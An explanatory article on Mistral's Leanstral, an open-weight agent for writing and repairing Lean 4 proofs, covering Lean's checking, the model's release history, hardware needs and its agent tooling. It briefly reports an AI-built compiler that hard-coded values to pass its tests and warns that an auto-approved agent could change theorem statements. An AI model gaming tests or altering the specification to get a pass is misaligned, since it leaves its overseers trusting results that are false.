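# Leanstral, Mistral's open-weight agent for formal proof in Lean 4

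## What does it mean to prove that code is correct in Lean 4?

Leanstral is a language model and coding agent that writes and repairs formal proofs in Lean 4. Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can use it to write programs, state exact mathematical claims about them, and have a computer check the proofs of those claims. Mistral AI, a French company, released Leanstral on 16 March 2026 and replaced it with Leanstral 1.5 that summer. The model has open weights, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, whether or not the training data and code are public. Mistral presents it as a foundation for "trustworthy vibe-coding", although most engineers would consider vibe-coding close to the opposite of trustworthy.

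### Vibe-coding and the limits of review

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. He described accepting every change an AI proposed without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment. *Vibe coding*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), makes the absence of review part of the definition. Everyday usage is looser, and within six weeks of the term's introduction Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, was objecting that people applied it to all programming with AI help. *Vibe Coding*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends the practice only for disposable software with a small audience, because the results are often insecure or wrong and hard to maintain.

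At software companies, a developer normally submits proposed changes as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the changes join the main code. AI has sped up the writing far more than the reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review made up for much of the decline. Developers reverted changes no more often than before, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add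 that many defects never lead to a revert. The company also placed no limit on AI spending, so its figures are probably more extreme than the average.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and analysed survey responses from 2,590 more. Since the arrival of AI-assisted authoring, 56% of respondents had found it harder to keep up with reviews, and 22% had found it easier. 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted (19% said less often), and 49% more often met authors who could not explain their own changes. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a regression in how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. These are recollections, and only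 9% of the people invited responded, but they are consistent with the logs from the other company. Respondents who used AI to review code reported no less trouble keeping up.

Approving code without comment is close to vibe-coding. Longer code takes more effort to read, so writing code faster makes the shortage of review worse. With formal proof, a person instead reads a short statement of what the program must do, and a machine checks that the program does it, however long the program is.

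### One function and one theorem

As a small example, the Lean code below defines a function that doubles a natural number (`Nat` is Lean's type for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) and then proves that the function doubles its input.

```lean
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
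    rw [double, ih, Nat.mul_succ]
```

The definition of `double` is the *implementation*, the code that runs. It handles zero directly and any larger number by doubling the number below it and adding 2. The *specification* is the formula `double n = 2 * n`, a formal statement of what the function must do, but not how. Everything after `by` is the *proof* that the implementation meets the specification for every `n`. A programmer could swap in a faster implementation and keep the specification, but the proof would then need repair. Making such repairs is a large part of what an agent like Leanstral is for.

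The proof consists of *tactics*, commands that transform what remains to be proved. Lean displays the remaining work as one or more *goals*. A goal, as the Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States* explains, consists of named assumptions and a desired conclusion, and the symbol `⊢` separates them. At the start there is one goal:

```
n : Nat
⊢ double n = 2 * n
```

The tactic `induction n` splits the goal in two. To prove a claim for all natural numbers, it is enough to prove it for 0 and to prove that whenever it holds for a number `k`, it also holds for `k + 1`.

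```
case zero
⊢ double 0 = 2 * 0

case succ
k : Nat
ih : double k = 2 * k
⊢ double (k + 1) = 2 * (k + 1)
```

The assumption `ih` is the induction hypothesis, which the proof can use in the `k + 1` case. In the zero case, the tactic `rfl` (for "reflexivity") closes the goal because both sides compute to 0, leaving only the second goal.

The `rw` tactic rewrites. Given an equation, it finds the left-hand side in the goal and puts the right-hand side in its place. The proof gives it three equations, which it applies in order. Rewriting with `double` uses the function's own definition and turns the goal into

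```
⊢ double k + 2 = 2 * (k + 1)
```

Rewriting with `ih` replaces `double k` by `2 * k`:

```
⊢ 2 * k + 2 = 2 * (k + 1)
```

The last equation, `Nat.mul_succ`, is a fact from Lean's library about multiplying by a successor. It expands the right-hand side:

```
⊢ 2 * k + 2 = 2 * k + 2
```

Both sides now match, `rw` closes the goal by reflexivity without further instruction, and Lean reports that no goals remain.

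If the programmer had mistakenly typed `double n + 1` in the third line, the same tactics would end at `2 * k + 1 = 2 * k + 2`, which is false, so no tactic could prove it. Lean would report an error and show the leftover goal, which points fairly directly to the bug.

Here the specification is about as simple as the code, so the proof doesn't save a reviewer any work. A proof is more useful when a short statement specifies what a complicated program must do. Textbook exercises already tend in this direction. For example, *Equality and Induction in Lean* defines a function that adds up the numbers to n one at a time, then uses induction and `rw` to show that twice its result always equals n(n + 1).

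### How Lean checks the proof

Tactics are instructions for building a proof. Lean accepts the proof only after checking the object they produce, called a proof term. In *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* (2021), de Moura and Ullrich describe a theorem as a definition whose result type is a proposition. Just as `5` is a value of type `Nat`, a correct proof of `double n = 2 * n` is a value whose type is that equation. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking its type, much as a compiler verifies that a function declared to return a number does return one.

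The work happens in stages, which the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. After parsing the text, Lean *elaborates* it. Elaboration expands the convenient notation, fills in details that the author left implicit and runs the tactics, and the result is a fully explicit term in a much simpler core language. For `double_eq`, that term has roughly this shape:

```
Nat.rec (proof for 0) (fun k ih => proof for k + 1) n
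```

`Nat.rec` is the basic recursion principle for natural numbers. Given evidence for 0 and a function that turns evidence for `k` into evidence for `k + 1`, it produces evidence for any `n`, so a proof of a few lines can cover infinitely many inputs. For 3, it applies the function three times, starting from the evidence for 0.

The elaborator translates the definition of `double` in a similar way, because the core language doesn't let a definition refer to itself. For a function like this one, the translation also proves that the recursion always stops. Soundness requires this, because endlessly circular proofs could establish any statement, including false ones.

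The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, then checks each finished term against its stated type. Lean's guarantee depends on this check. Parsing, tactics and library automation can be arbitrarily complex because the kernel checks what they produce. According to *Tactic Proofs* in the Lean Language Reference, the worst a buggy tactic can produce is a confusing error message, not a false theorem. The standard kernel is written in C++, and other people have written independent ones in Rust and Lean. A June 2026 talk from the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a public site that hosts such kernels so that disagreements between them can expose bugs.

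Barring a fault in the kernel or its surroundings, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. This suits language models, because a wrong proof only wastes some computing time, and the system can try again until an attempt passes. Researchers therefore often report *pass@k*, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Repeated attempts are much less useful with ordinary code, because someone still has to work out which one is correct.

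### Placeholders, axioms and the library

In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof of any goal. The file still compiles, with the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", but the goal remains unproved. People use `sorry` constantly for work in progress. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post by an engineer at the formal methods company Galois, describes directing Anthropic's Claude Code agent through the formalization of an old research paper. The agent first wrote each theorem with `sorry`, then tried to prove it in a later step. Proving individual theorems was a modest part of the job. Much of the effort went into choosing definitions, breaking large claims into smaller ones and rebuilding everything when an early choice turned out to be wrong. The post calls this *proof engineering*, by analogy with software engineering.

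`sorry` uses an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms. One lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type, another treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, and the third governs constructions that merge related elements into one. Users can add more, at their own risk. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual declares falsehood an axiom and then proves in one line that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts the proof because it follows from that axiom. For this reason, Lean records which axioms each theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The command `#print axioms double_eq` would list them, including `sorryAx` if the proof or any theorem it depends on still used `sorry`.

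Lean proofs usually build on existing results, such as those in *Mathlib*, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, begun in 2017. It had roughly half a million lines of code in 2021, according to de Moura and Ullrich, and more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors by June 2026, according to the Lean talk that month. Some of this mathematics is useful for software in ways that are not obvious. For example, Amazon's cloud division deploys a verified tool for adding statistical noise to private data, and the tool's correctness proof uses Fourier analysis from Mathlib. The library's size also makes it hard for people and AI agents to find the fact they need, which may well already exist under a name they would not guess.

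Lean users can see the remaining goals as they write a proof. As Lean elaborates a file, it stores the goals, types and other details for each place in the text. A background program called the *language server* sends them to the editor and updates them as the text changes. The goals in the `double` example are what a user would see as they moved the cursor through the proof. An AI agent can query the same information, so it can respond to the exact goal on which a proof got stuck.

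### A proof and a test

Most programmers gain confidence in code by testing it. A test of `double` might run it on 0, 1 and 10 and compare the answers with 0, 2 and 20. Consider a version with a planted fault:

```lean
def badDouble (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1000003 then 0 else 2 * n
```

Every test will pass unless one happens to use 1,000,003. An attempted proof that `badDouble n = 2 * n` must cover both branches of the `if`, and one branch leaves the goal `0 = 2 * n` with the assumption `n = 1000003`. That goal is false, so the proof fails, and nobody has to guess where the fault is beforehand.

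Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that this difference matters more as AI writes more code. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he says that a system that optimizes hard enough can overfit any fixed set of tests. He cites an AI-built C compiler that, by his account, hard-coded values to pass its test suite. He also reports that a colleague had Claude, with minimal guidance, convert the widely used compression library zlib into Lean and prove a theorem about the result. The theorem states that compressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data. No test suite could cover even a tiny fraction of those inputs. The size limit was a by-product of how the AI built its proof, and the version in the June talk lets the caller choose the limit.

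Tests take less effort than proofs, and they run the real program on a real machine. A proof covers only the property stated in the theorem. The theorem about `double`, for example, doesn't cover speed, and the function is very slow for large numbers because it counts down one step at a time. The zlib theorem would also hold for a compressor that never made anything smaller. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary.

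Proof changes what a person has to read. The kernel can check the argument, while a person checks that the formal statement means what they intended. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, compares this to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof beyond most readers. Checking the statement is still real work, and Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than none. For programs, De Moura suggests a shortcut in which a person writes a slow version that is obviously right, and the AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always agree. He thinks writing specifications is generally easier than writing optimised code. That seems plausible for compression or sorting, though he offers no measurements, and it might not hold for a payroll system with forty years of exceptions.

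### Where Lean came from, and the alternatives

De Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. He had already built Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that automatically decides whether formulas in a restricted logical language can be true. Z3 was good at finding bugs, but proofs about whole programs tended to break after small edits to the code. According to the slides *Lean 4* (de Moura and Ullrich, 2021), Lean began as a library for automating proofs in other systems. It later became a standalone prover, and more mathematicians adopted it than its designers had probably planned for.

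Lean 4, which appeared at the beginning of 2021, is a rewrite of the system in Lean itself. In Lean 3, users could not change many parts of the system without editing its C++ source, and the proof automation they wrote ran slowly because Lean interpreted it. Lean 4 compiles this automation to C. It is also practical for writing ordinary programs, so code and the proofs about it can be in the same file.

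The prover most similar to Lean is Rocq, formerly called Coq. In both, tactics build a term and a kernel checks it; Rocq's kernel checks terms in its *Core language*. Isabelle is also an interactive prover, but it usually uses higher-order logic, which lacks the rich types that Lean and Rocq use to express propositions. In Dafny and Verus, programmers instead annotate their code with conditions that must hold, and an SMT solver tries to prove them without a hand-written proof. Dafny is its own language, while Verus checks Rust programs.

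De Moura considers solver-based tools a poor fit for AI. He argues that a bare pass or fail gives a model little to learn from, and that proofs can break when the solver changes. He has an obvious stake in the comparison, but he also wrote one of the leading solvers. Still, this kind of automation already works at enormous scale. The Galois post notes that Amazon runs SMT queries about storage permissions a billion times a day, with nobody writing a proof. Solver-based tools handle a narrower range of statements than Lean, which can express almost anything a mathematician can but needs someone to supply the proof.

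## What did Mistral release in March 2026, and what followed?

Mistral presented Leanstral as a first step towards coding agents that prove their own work. "Instead of debugging machine-generated logic, humans dictate what they want," the company said, and the agent then writes the code and proves that it meets a strict specification. De Moura recommends much the same division of labour. Mistral does not specify in the announcement who turns the human's request into a formal specification.

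Developers could use the model in three ways. They could download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. They could run it in Mistral Vibe, the company's coding agent, where the command `/leanstall` adds a Lean mode and `vibe --agent lean` starts it. Vibe is Leanstral's *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, files and a loop in which to act. Developers could also call the model from their own programs through an online endpoint, `labs-leanstral-2603`, which Mistral described as free or nearly free.

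Mistral said it would keep the endpoint this accessible for a limited period, to collect feedback and usage data for its next models. Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* uses the prefix `labs-` for free, experimental models that Mistral can change without notice and doesn't recommend for production. Users of these models can't opt out of data collection. Companies with confidential source code therefore had a good reason to run the weights themselves, as did researchers who needed the model to stay the same between experiments.

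The release coincided with GTC, NVIDIA's AI conference in San Jose. NVIDIA's chief executive gave the keynote that day, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was on the programme of the show before it, according to live coverage from NVIDIA (2026). In a press release the same day, NVIDIA introduced Mistral as a founding member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that will develop open models together. The press release doesn't mention Leanstral, and Mistral's announcement of Leanstral doesn't mention GTC, but a newsletter article, *Own Your Intelligence*, lists Leanstral among four announcements that Mistral made at the conference. There is no sign that NVIDIA helped to build Leanstral.

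### Leanstral 1.5 and the end of the free endpoint

Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the release of Leanstral 1.5 to 30 June. Mistral retired the March model from its servers the same day, after three and a half months, and publicly announced the new version on 2 July. Leanstral 1.5 has the same size and licence as the March model, and Mistral reports higher benchmark scores for it.

In March, Mistral also promised a technical report on the training and the release of FLTEval, a benchmark built from pull requests to the Lean project that formalises Fermat's Last Theorem. Mistral released FLTEval as open source with *Leanstral 1.5* (Mistral AI, 2026), which outlines the training in a few paragraphs, in much less detail than technical reports usually give.

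The second endpoint lasted three months. On 29 September, Mistral marked Leanstral 1.5 as deprecated, with retirement due the next day. Mistral's policy is to give a month's notice for Labs models. The changelog entry for the June release gives 30 September as the retirement date, so users who read it may have had a longer warning. Mistral deprecated a document-reading model and a general language model on the same day and named a successor for each, but it named none for Leanstral.

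The changelog, which runs to 22 October 2026, lists no later Leanstral. *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1*, a listing from Opper, which sells access to many developers' models, describes version 1.5.1 as the current revision but offers no way to call it. Mistral can update Labs models without notice, so 1.5.1 may have been a small change to the hosted model, and the listing is weak evidence of a new release. Mistral AI's governance page, *Leanstral*, still marks both versions as active, perhaps because the weights remain available.

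Once Mistral retires a model, requests to its endpoint fail. Vibe's Lean mode uses Mistral's servers by default, so since the end of September people who want Leanstral have had to run the weights themselves or find another company that hosts them. The model's size therefore matters more than it did in March.

### A large model that uses little of itself at a time

Leanstral is a specialised version of Mistral Small 4, a general model for chat, reasoning, images and coding that Mistral released on the same day. Both are *mixtures of experts*. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it passes each token through a stack of layers. A conventional "dense" model uses all the parameters in a layer to process every token. In a mixture of experts, much of each layer is divided into separate blocks, the experts. A small routing network scores the experts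 for each token, only the highest-scoring ones run, and the layer combines their outputs. The division of work among the experts emerges during training, rather than being assigned by subject, and is often hard to describe.

Leanstral has 128 experts and runs 4 of them for each token. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model card that accompanies the weights, gives a total of 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active for any one token. (The announcements round this down to 6 billion.) The active share is

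```
6.5 / 119 ≈ 0.055, or about 5.5%
```

This is more than 4/128, which is about 3.1%, because some parts of the network run for every token whichever experts the router picks. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of the split. Let S be the parameters that always run and E the parameters in the experts, both in billions. Since 4 of 128 experts is one in 32,

```
S + E      = 119
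S + E / 32 = 6.5
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives E ≈ 116 and S ≈ 3. Nearly all of the model's parameters are in its experts. For each token, it uses about 3.6 billion expert parameters and 2.9 billion shared ones.

This design makes Leanstral faster and cheaper to run than a dense model of the same size. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, not counting the extra work of attending to a long text. Leanstral therefore needs about 13 billion operations per token, while the dense model would need about 238 billion. The savings are especially useful in theorem proving, because an agent may write millions of tokens on one hard theorem or make many attempts at it, and Lean can reject the failed attempts with little computation.

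The *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens. Mistral recommends staying at or below 200,000. The model also accepts images, and users can switch its step-by-step reasoning on or off. Mistral recommends leaving it on for complex prompts.

### What it takes to run Leanstral

A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so a server has to keep all 119 billion parameters ready. How much memory that takes depends on the number of bits used to store each one:

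| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 238 GB |
| 8 | 119 GB |
| 4 | about 60 GB |
| 3 | about 45 GB |

According to *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16*, the developer sahilchachra's page for a 16-bit conversion, Mistral published the Leanstral 1.5 weights at 8 bits. Converting them to 16 bits doubles the memory and adds no information, though some software may require it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, reports a 242 GB download for that model, which is close to the 16-bit figure, but this is only a loose check because a download can contain the same weights in two formats.

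A server also needs memory to cache intermediate results from every token in the context. This cache grows with the length of the text and the number of proofs in progress. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the 8-bit weights need two of them, which leaves about 40 GB free. The 16-bit weights would almost fill three, with too little room left for the cache, so in practice the minimum is four.

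Mistral's instructions fit these estimates. They use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and split Leanstral 1.5 across four graphics processors with the context limited to 200,000 tokens. The command in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) runs the general model of the same size on two processors at full context. Serious use realistically requires two to four data-centre chips, which a company or university department can afford but few individuals can. Connecting Vibe to such a server takes only a short configuration file.

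Other developers have made smaller versions, as the licence allows. sahilchachra suggests a 4-bit build for a single graphics processor, and mvid's *Leanstral 2603 MLX 3bit* is a 3-bit version of the March model for Apple computers. Storing parameters this coarsely can make a model less capable. Conversion can also cause other problems. sahilchachra doesn't guarantee that the 16-bit version works beyond about 8,000 tokens of context, which an agent exploring a repository would soon exceed. A degraded model would probably find fewer proofs, but Lean would still reject its mistakes, so the loss is less dangerous here than in ordinary programming. Mistral advises in its model card that people who get poor results locally use its online service instead, but this stopped being an option in September.

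### How open is it?

Mistral calls Leanstral open source, and by July its phrase was "fully open-sourced". The parts differ a good deal in how open they are:

| Part | Public? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, for both versions, under Apache 2.0 |
| Evaluation code (FLTEval) | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Proof checker used in training | The original tool is public; Mistral used a modified copy |
| Training data | No |
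| Training code and environments | No |

The proof checker is a version of *SafeVerify*, a community script that compares a submitted Lean file with the theorems it was supposed to prove and guards against tricks such as added axioms. Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 with its own modified copy. The original is in Lean's public package registry, but the announcements and model cards don't provide Leanstral's training data or training code.

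"Open weights" is the accurate term for Leanstral, though "open source" is fair for FLTEval. Open-source software comes with source code that people can change and use to rebuild the program. Model weights are more like the finished program. Users can run Leanstral, study its behaviour and train it further on their own proofs, but they can't rebuild it or check whether its training data included benchmark problems.

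The open weights have already made a practical difference. When Mistral shut its own endpoints, people who had downloaded Leanstral lost the free computing but could still run the model. Anthropic's Claude models, which Mistral compared with Leanstral in March, are available only as a service, so their users depend on Anthropic to keep each version running.

### Was it the first?

In its March announcement, Mistral called Leanstral "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4". In the changelog and on the model's documentation page, it wrote "our first" instead, a much smaller claim that is hard to dispute. Whether Leanstral was the first from any developer depends on what counts as an agent and which parts must be open for it to count as open-source.

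Open-weight models for Lean were already common. *Lea* (2026), a paper about an agent that helps mathematicians formalise their work, cites several, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, all from 2025. Their developers trained them mainly to prove one statement at a time, often a competition problem. Some can revise a proof after seeing Lean's error messages, but they were not designed to navigate a project with hundreds of files. In March, Mistral likewise distinguished Leanstral from systems that "focus on single math problems".

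Numina-Lean-Agent, which appeared in January 2026, two months before Leanstral, is a more awkward case for Mistral. Its full title, as cited in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), describes it as "an open and general agentic reasoning system for formal mathematics". Its Lean tools are open, but it runs on Claude Code, so the model that does the reasoning is closed. In its announcement, Mistral dismisses such systems as wrappers around large generalist models.

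An even earlier project had almost the same goal as Leanstral. On 15 July 2025, a developer using the name GasStationManager (2025) presented a web app on the Lean community's chat forum in *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding*. The user writes or picks a formal specification, and an AI agent tries to write both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The user also chooses a general model for the agent, such as Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek, and supplies the access key. An open-source program called LeanTool lets the agent fix syntax errors over several rounds. The app also tests the code on generated inputs, which can expose a wrong program before the agent tries to prove it correct. SafeVerify checks the final result. The developer called the app a proof of concept and an initial alpha release.

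So open Lean models and open Lean agents both existed before March 2026. Mistral combined the two by training an open-weight model to work as an agent in realistic Lean repositories. None of these earlier systems had that combination, so the claim holds in this narrower sense.

In the 2025 discussion, GasStationManager also suggested training a model by reinforcement learning while it used Lean tools over many turns, but had neither the budget nor the expertise for large-scale training. Mistral had both, and later trained Leanstral 1.5 in much this way, using a descendant of the app's own proof checker to judge its work in repositories. GasStationManager also argued, more firmly than Mistral has, that people should "own" the specification and take responsibility for it.

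## How does the agent work with Lean, step by step?

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, in this case Mistral Vibe, to act on it. On each turn, Vibe sends Leanstral the conversation so far and a list of tools. Leanstral can reply with a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. Vibe carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and starts the next turn. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, according to *Vibe*, architecture documentation that outsiders compiled from the program's source code.

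### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a programmer changes `double n + 2` to `2 + double n` in the last line of the function `double`. The function still returns the same values, but the proof of `double_eq` no longer compiles. The programmer asks Leanstral to repair the proof without changing the theorem.

Vibe starts by giving the model an overview of the project's files and recent changes. Leanstral can then search for `double_eq`, read the file and ask Lean for the goals around the `rw` line. Before that line, the goal is the same as in the original proof. After it, with the same assumptions, one goal remains:

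```
⊢ 2 + 2 * k = 2 * k + 2
```

The message "compilation failed" would fit a missing import, a misspelt name, a badly chosen induction or a false theorem. The goal rules out nearly all of these. The three rewrites still work, and the two sides differ only in the order of an addition. Lean's library has a theorem for this, `Nat.add_comm`, so Leanstral edits the line:

```lean
    rw [double, ih, Nat.mul_succ, Nat.add_comm]
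```

It then checks the file again, and Lean reports no remaining goals. If the leftover goal were false, as it was with the typo `double n + 1`, Leanstral should report a bug in the function instead of trying more tactics.

For harder failures, Lean can show where the proof got stuck, but not whether the mathematical idea is wrong or the Lean code expresses a good idea badly. *Magenta* (Leang, Li et al., 2026) describes a system for competition problems that uses Leanstral 1.5 to write the proofs and another language model to classify each failure. If the Lean code is wrong, the system prompts Leanstral for a new proof and includes Lean's error message. If the mathematics is wrong, it sends the problem back to the model that worked out the solution. In one problem, that model had derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, an error that no change to the Lean code could have fixed.

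In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) measured how much a loop of this kind helps general-purpose models. The older method began each try with a fresh prompt containing the last submission and Lean's error. Yao's agent kept the whole conversation, reasoned before answering and could search Mathlib. On 423 tasks that required verified code, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% with the older method, compared with 60.3% using Yao's agent with ten model calls and 95.0% with fifty. Yao changed several things at once, and both methods passed on Lean's errors, so error messages or goals alone can't explain the gain. Searching may have helped, since GPT-5.4 made about five searches for every submission over the first ten calls, while the weakest of the six models made nearly four submissions for every search.

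Yao's loop stops early only when Lean verifies a submission. Vibe is a general coding tool, and its loop stops when the model requests no further actions. A Leanstral run can therefore end with or without a valid proof, and the user still needs a clean build and a list of the theorem's axioms to tell which.

### Files, commands and permission

Vibe provides the usual tools of a coding agent. Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe*, the program's introductory documentation, lists tools for reading, writing and editing files, searching text, running shell commands, keeping a to-do list and asking the user questions. The agent can also hand a subtask, such as exploring the codebase, to a separate agent with its own context. These tools are enough to prove theorems because the agent can edit a file, run Lean's build command, `lake build`, and read the errors.

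Shell access also lets an agent do damage, so Vibe asks the user before it takes certain actions. By default, it applies file edits without asking but requests approval for shell commands, according to Mistral AI's *Vibe Code*. The Lean mode may be stricter, since the model card describes `--yolo` as the way to approve the model's changes automatically. According to Mistral AI's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, harmless commands such as listing a directory run without approval, users can allow others such as `lake build` to do the same, and Vibe asks before it touches anything outside the project's directory. If the user refuses a request, Vibe tells the model, which can try something else.

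In the model card, Mistral tells users to let Leanstral work for hours on a hard problem, but a run that waits for approvals can't get far while its user is asleep. Automatic approval solves this, though Mistral reserves it for isolated, disposable environments. Lean's kernel doesn't check shell commands, so it can't prevent one from deleting a directory. Automatic approval also lets the agent change a theorem's statement as easily as its proof, so users who leave Leanstral alone overnight should compare the theorem statements with the originals in the morning, even if everything compiles.

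### What lean-lsp-mcp adds

The agent can find a project's errors by running a full build, but this is a slow way to check a single line. *lean-lsp-mcp* (Dressler, 2025) provides a faster way through Lean's language server. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Mistral trained the March model specifically to work well with lean-lsp-mcp and highly recommends installing it, though this is optional.

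Its most useful tools for writing proofs are these:

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | Errors, warnings and notes for a file, with their positions |
| `lean_goal` | The goals at a position, or before and after a whole line |
| `lean_multi_attempt` | The new goals and any errors for each of several tactics tried at one place |
| `lean_hover_info` | The documentation and type of a name |
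| `lean_local_search` | Matching definitions and theorems in the project and Lean's standard library |
| `lean_leansearch` | Mathlib theorems that match a description in ordinary language |
| `lean_loogle` | Theorems that match a name or a formula pattern |
| `lean_state_search` | Theorems that might apply to the current goal |
| `lean_run_code` | The output or errors from a separate piece of code |
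| `lean_verify` | The axioms behind a theorem, and warnings about suspicious source code |

In the `double` repair, Leanstral could have used `lean_multi_attempt` to try three tactics on the leftover goal without editing the file. The tactic `rfl` fails because the two sides don't compute to the same expression while `k` is unknown. Both `rw [Nat.add_comm]` and `omega`, which automatically proves many facts about whole-number arithmetic, succeed.

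The model also receives a short description of each tool. In a listing on Glama, a directory of such tool servers, `lean_goal` is described as the "MOST IMPORTANT tool", to be used often. Models often invent plausible theorem names, and the search tools can confirm that a name exists before a proof depends on it. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on verifying reformulated optimisation problems, credits `lean_hover_info` with reducing hallucination, but this describes the tool's purpose, not a measured effect.

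Other developers have arrived at much the same design. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an interface to the same language server, through which an agent gets the errors and goals that a developer would see in an editor. In the paper, the agent repeatedly attempts a proof, inspects the result, searches the library, edits and rechecks.

Speed is still a constraint. Most of the external search services accept only three requests every 30 seconds, which an agent can easily exceed. Large projects also take a long time to load. Vibe normally gives an external tool 60 seconds to respond, but Mistral's suggested settings for lean-lsp-mcp allow ten minutes.

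### When the context fills up

Every file, error and goal the agent reads takes up space in the conversation. For Leanstral 1.5, Mistral AI sets *compaction*, which replaces earlier work with a summary, to begin at 168,000 tokens. That is 32,000 below the recommended limit of 200,000. Mistral's sample code also limits replies to 32,000 tokens, and the margin is probably there so that a long reply started just below the threshold can finish.

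The model that does the work also writes the summary unless the user chooses another model, according to Mistral AI's *Configuration reference*. The agent then continues with only its standing instructions and the summary. OpenAI's Codex agent also keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's recent messages, according to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), but discards its own earlier replies, tool results and file contents. In very long sessions, each compaction loses more detail.

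Summarizing the conversation does less harm in a proof project than in most work, because the files remain on disk, each `sorry` marks an unfinished part, and Lean can recompute any goal on request. Failed attempts are harder to recover. If the agent spends an hour discovering that induction on a certain variable leads nowhere and the summary omits this, nothing in the files will stop it from trying again. The summary may also lose the user's original wording, for example by reducing "Do not change the theorem" to "repair the proof". Users can put such rules in `AGENTS.md`, which Vibe loads with its own instructions, so the rules don't depend on the summary.

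Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 on tasks that required several compactions, and one of its demonstrations, a proof about AVL trees, went through 22.

### An alias that `rw` could not see through

Mistral's March announcement includes a repair that is subtler than a reversed addition. A user of the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, had a script that stopped compiling in Lean 4.29.0-rc6, a test version of an upcoming release. The script defined a new name for the type of lists of true-or-false values:

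```lean
def T2 := List Bool
```

An `rw` step then failed to find the pattern `(L2 n).length`, although it seemed to be right there in the goal.

The reason is how Lean compares expressions. Two expressions are *definitionally equal* if Lean can reduce them to the same thing by computing and replacing names with their definitions, without needing a theorem. This is why `rfl` could prove `double 0 = 2 * 0`. `T2` and `List Bool` are also definitionally equal, so the kernel treats them as the same type.

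Tactics are more selective about which names they unfold. When `rw` looks for a pattern, it may have to compare it with many parts of the goal. Unfolding every definition each time would be slow and could produce surprising matches. Lean therefore gives each definition a level of *transparency*, which controls how readily tactics unfold it. A smaller example shows the effect:

```lean
def two := 2

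example (n : Nat) (h : n + 2 = 5) : n + two = 5 := by
  rw [h]
```

This fails because `rw` looks for `n + 2`, finds `n + two` and does not unfold `two`. Replacing `rw [h]` with `exact h` works because `exact` compares the whole statement with `h`, unfolding ordinary definitions as needed. Writing `abbrev two := 2` also works, because `abbrev` marks a definition as an abbreviation that `rw` can unfold while matching.

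With a type alias, the mismatch can be invisible. Lean stores types inside expressions that it doesn't normally print, so two copies of `(L2 n).length` can look identical on the screen while one involves `T2` and the other `List Bool`. Leanstral's repair was to change one word:

```lean
abbrev T2 := List Bool
```

The alias was already definitionally equal to the original type under `def`, so Mistral AI is slightly inaccurate when it says in the announcement that `abbrev` makes them so. Switching to `abbrev` changes only how readily tactics use the equality.

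Leanstral found the repair by writing test code that reproduced the failure, which is the best part of the demonstration. Mistral had not trained it on this version of Lean, so it could not have remembered the new behaviour. Upgrades to Lean cause such problems fairly often. Mitra (2026), in *Regression*, told the Lean community's forum that a proof had broken under an earlier test version of the same release because the automatic simplifier `simp` could no longer complete a step that `rw` still could.

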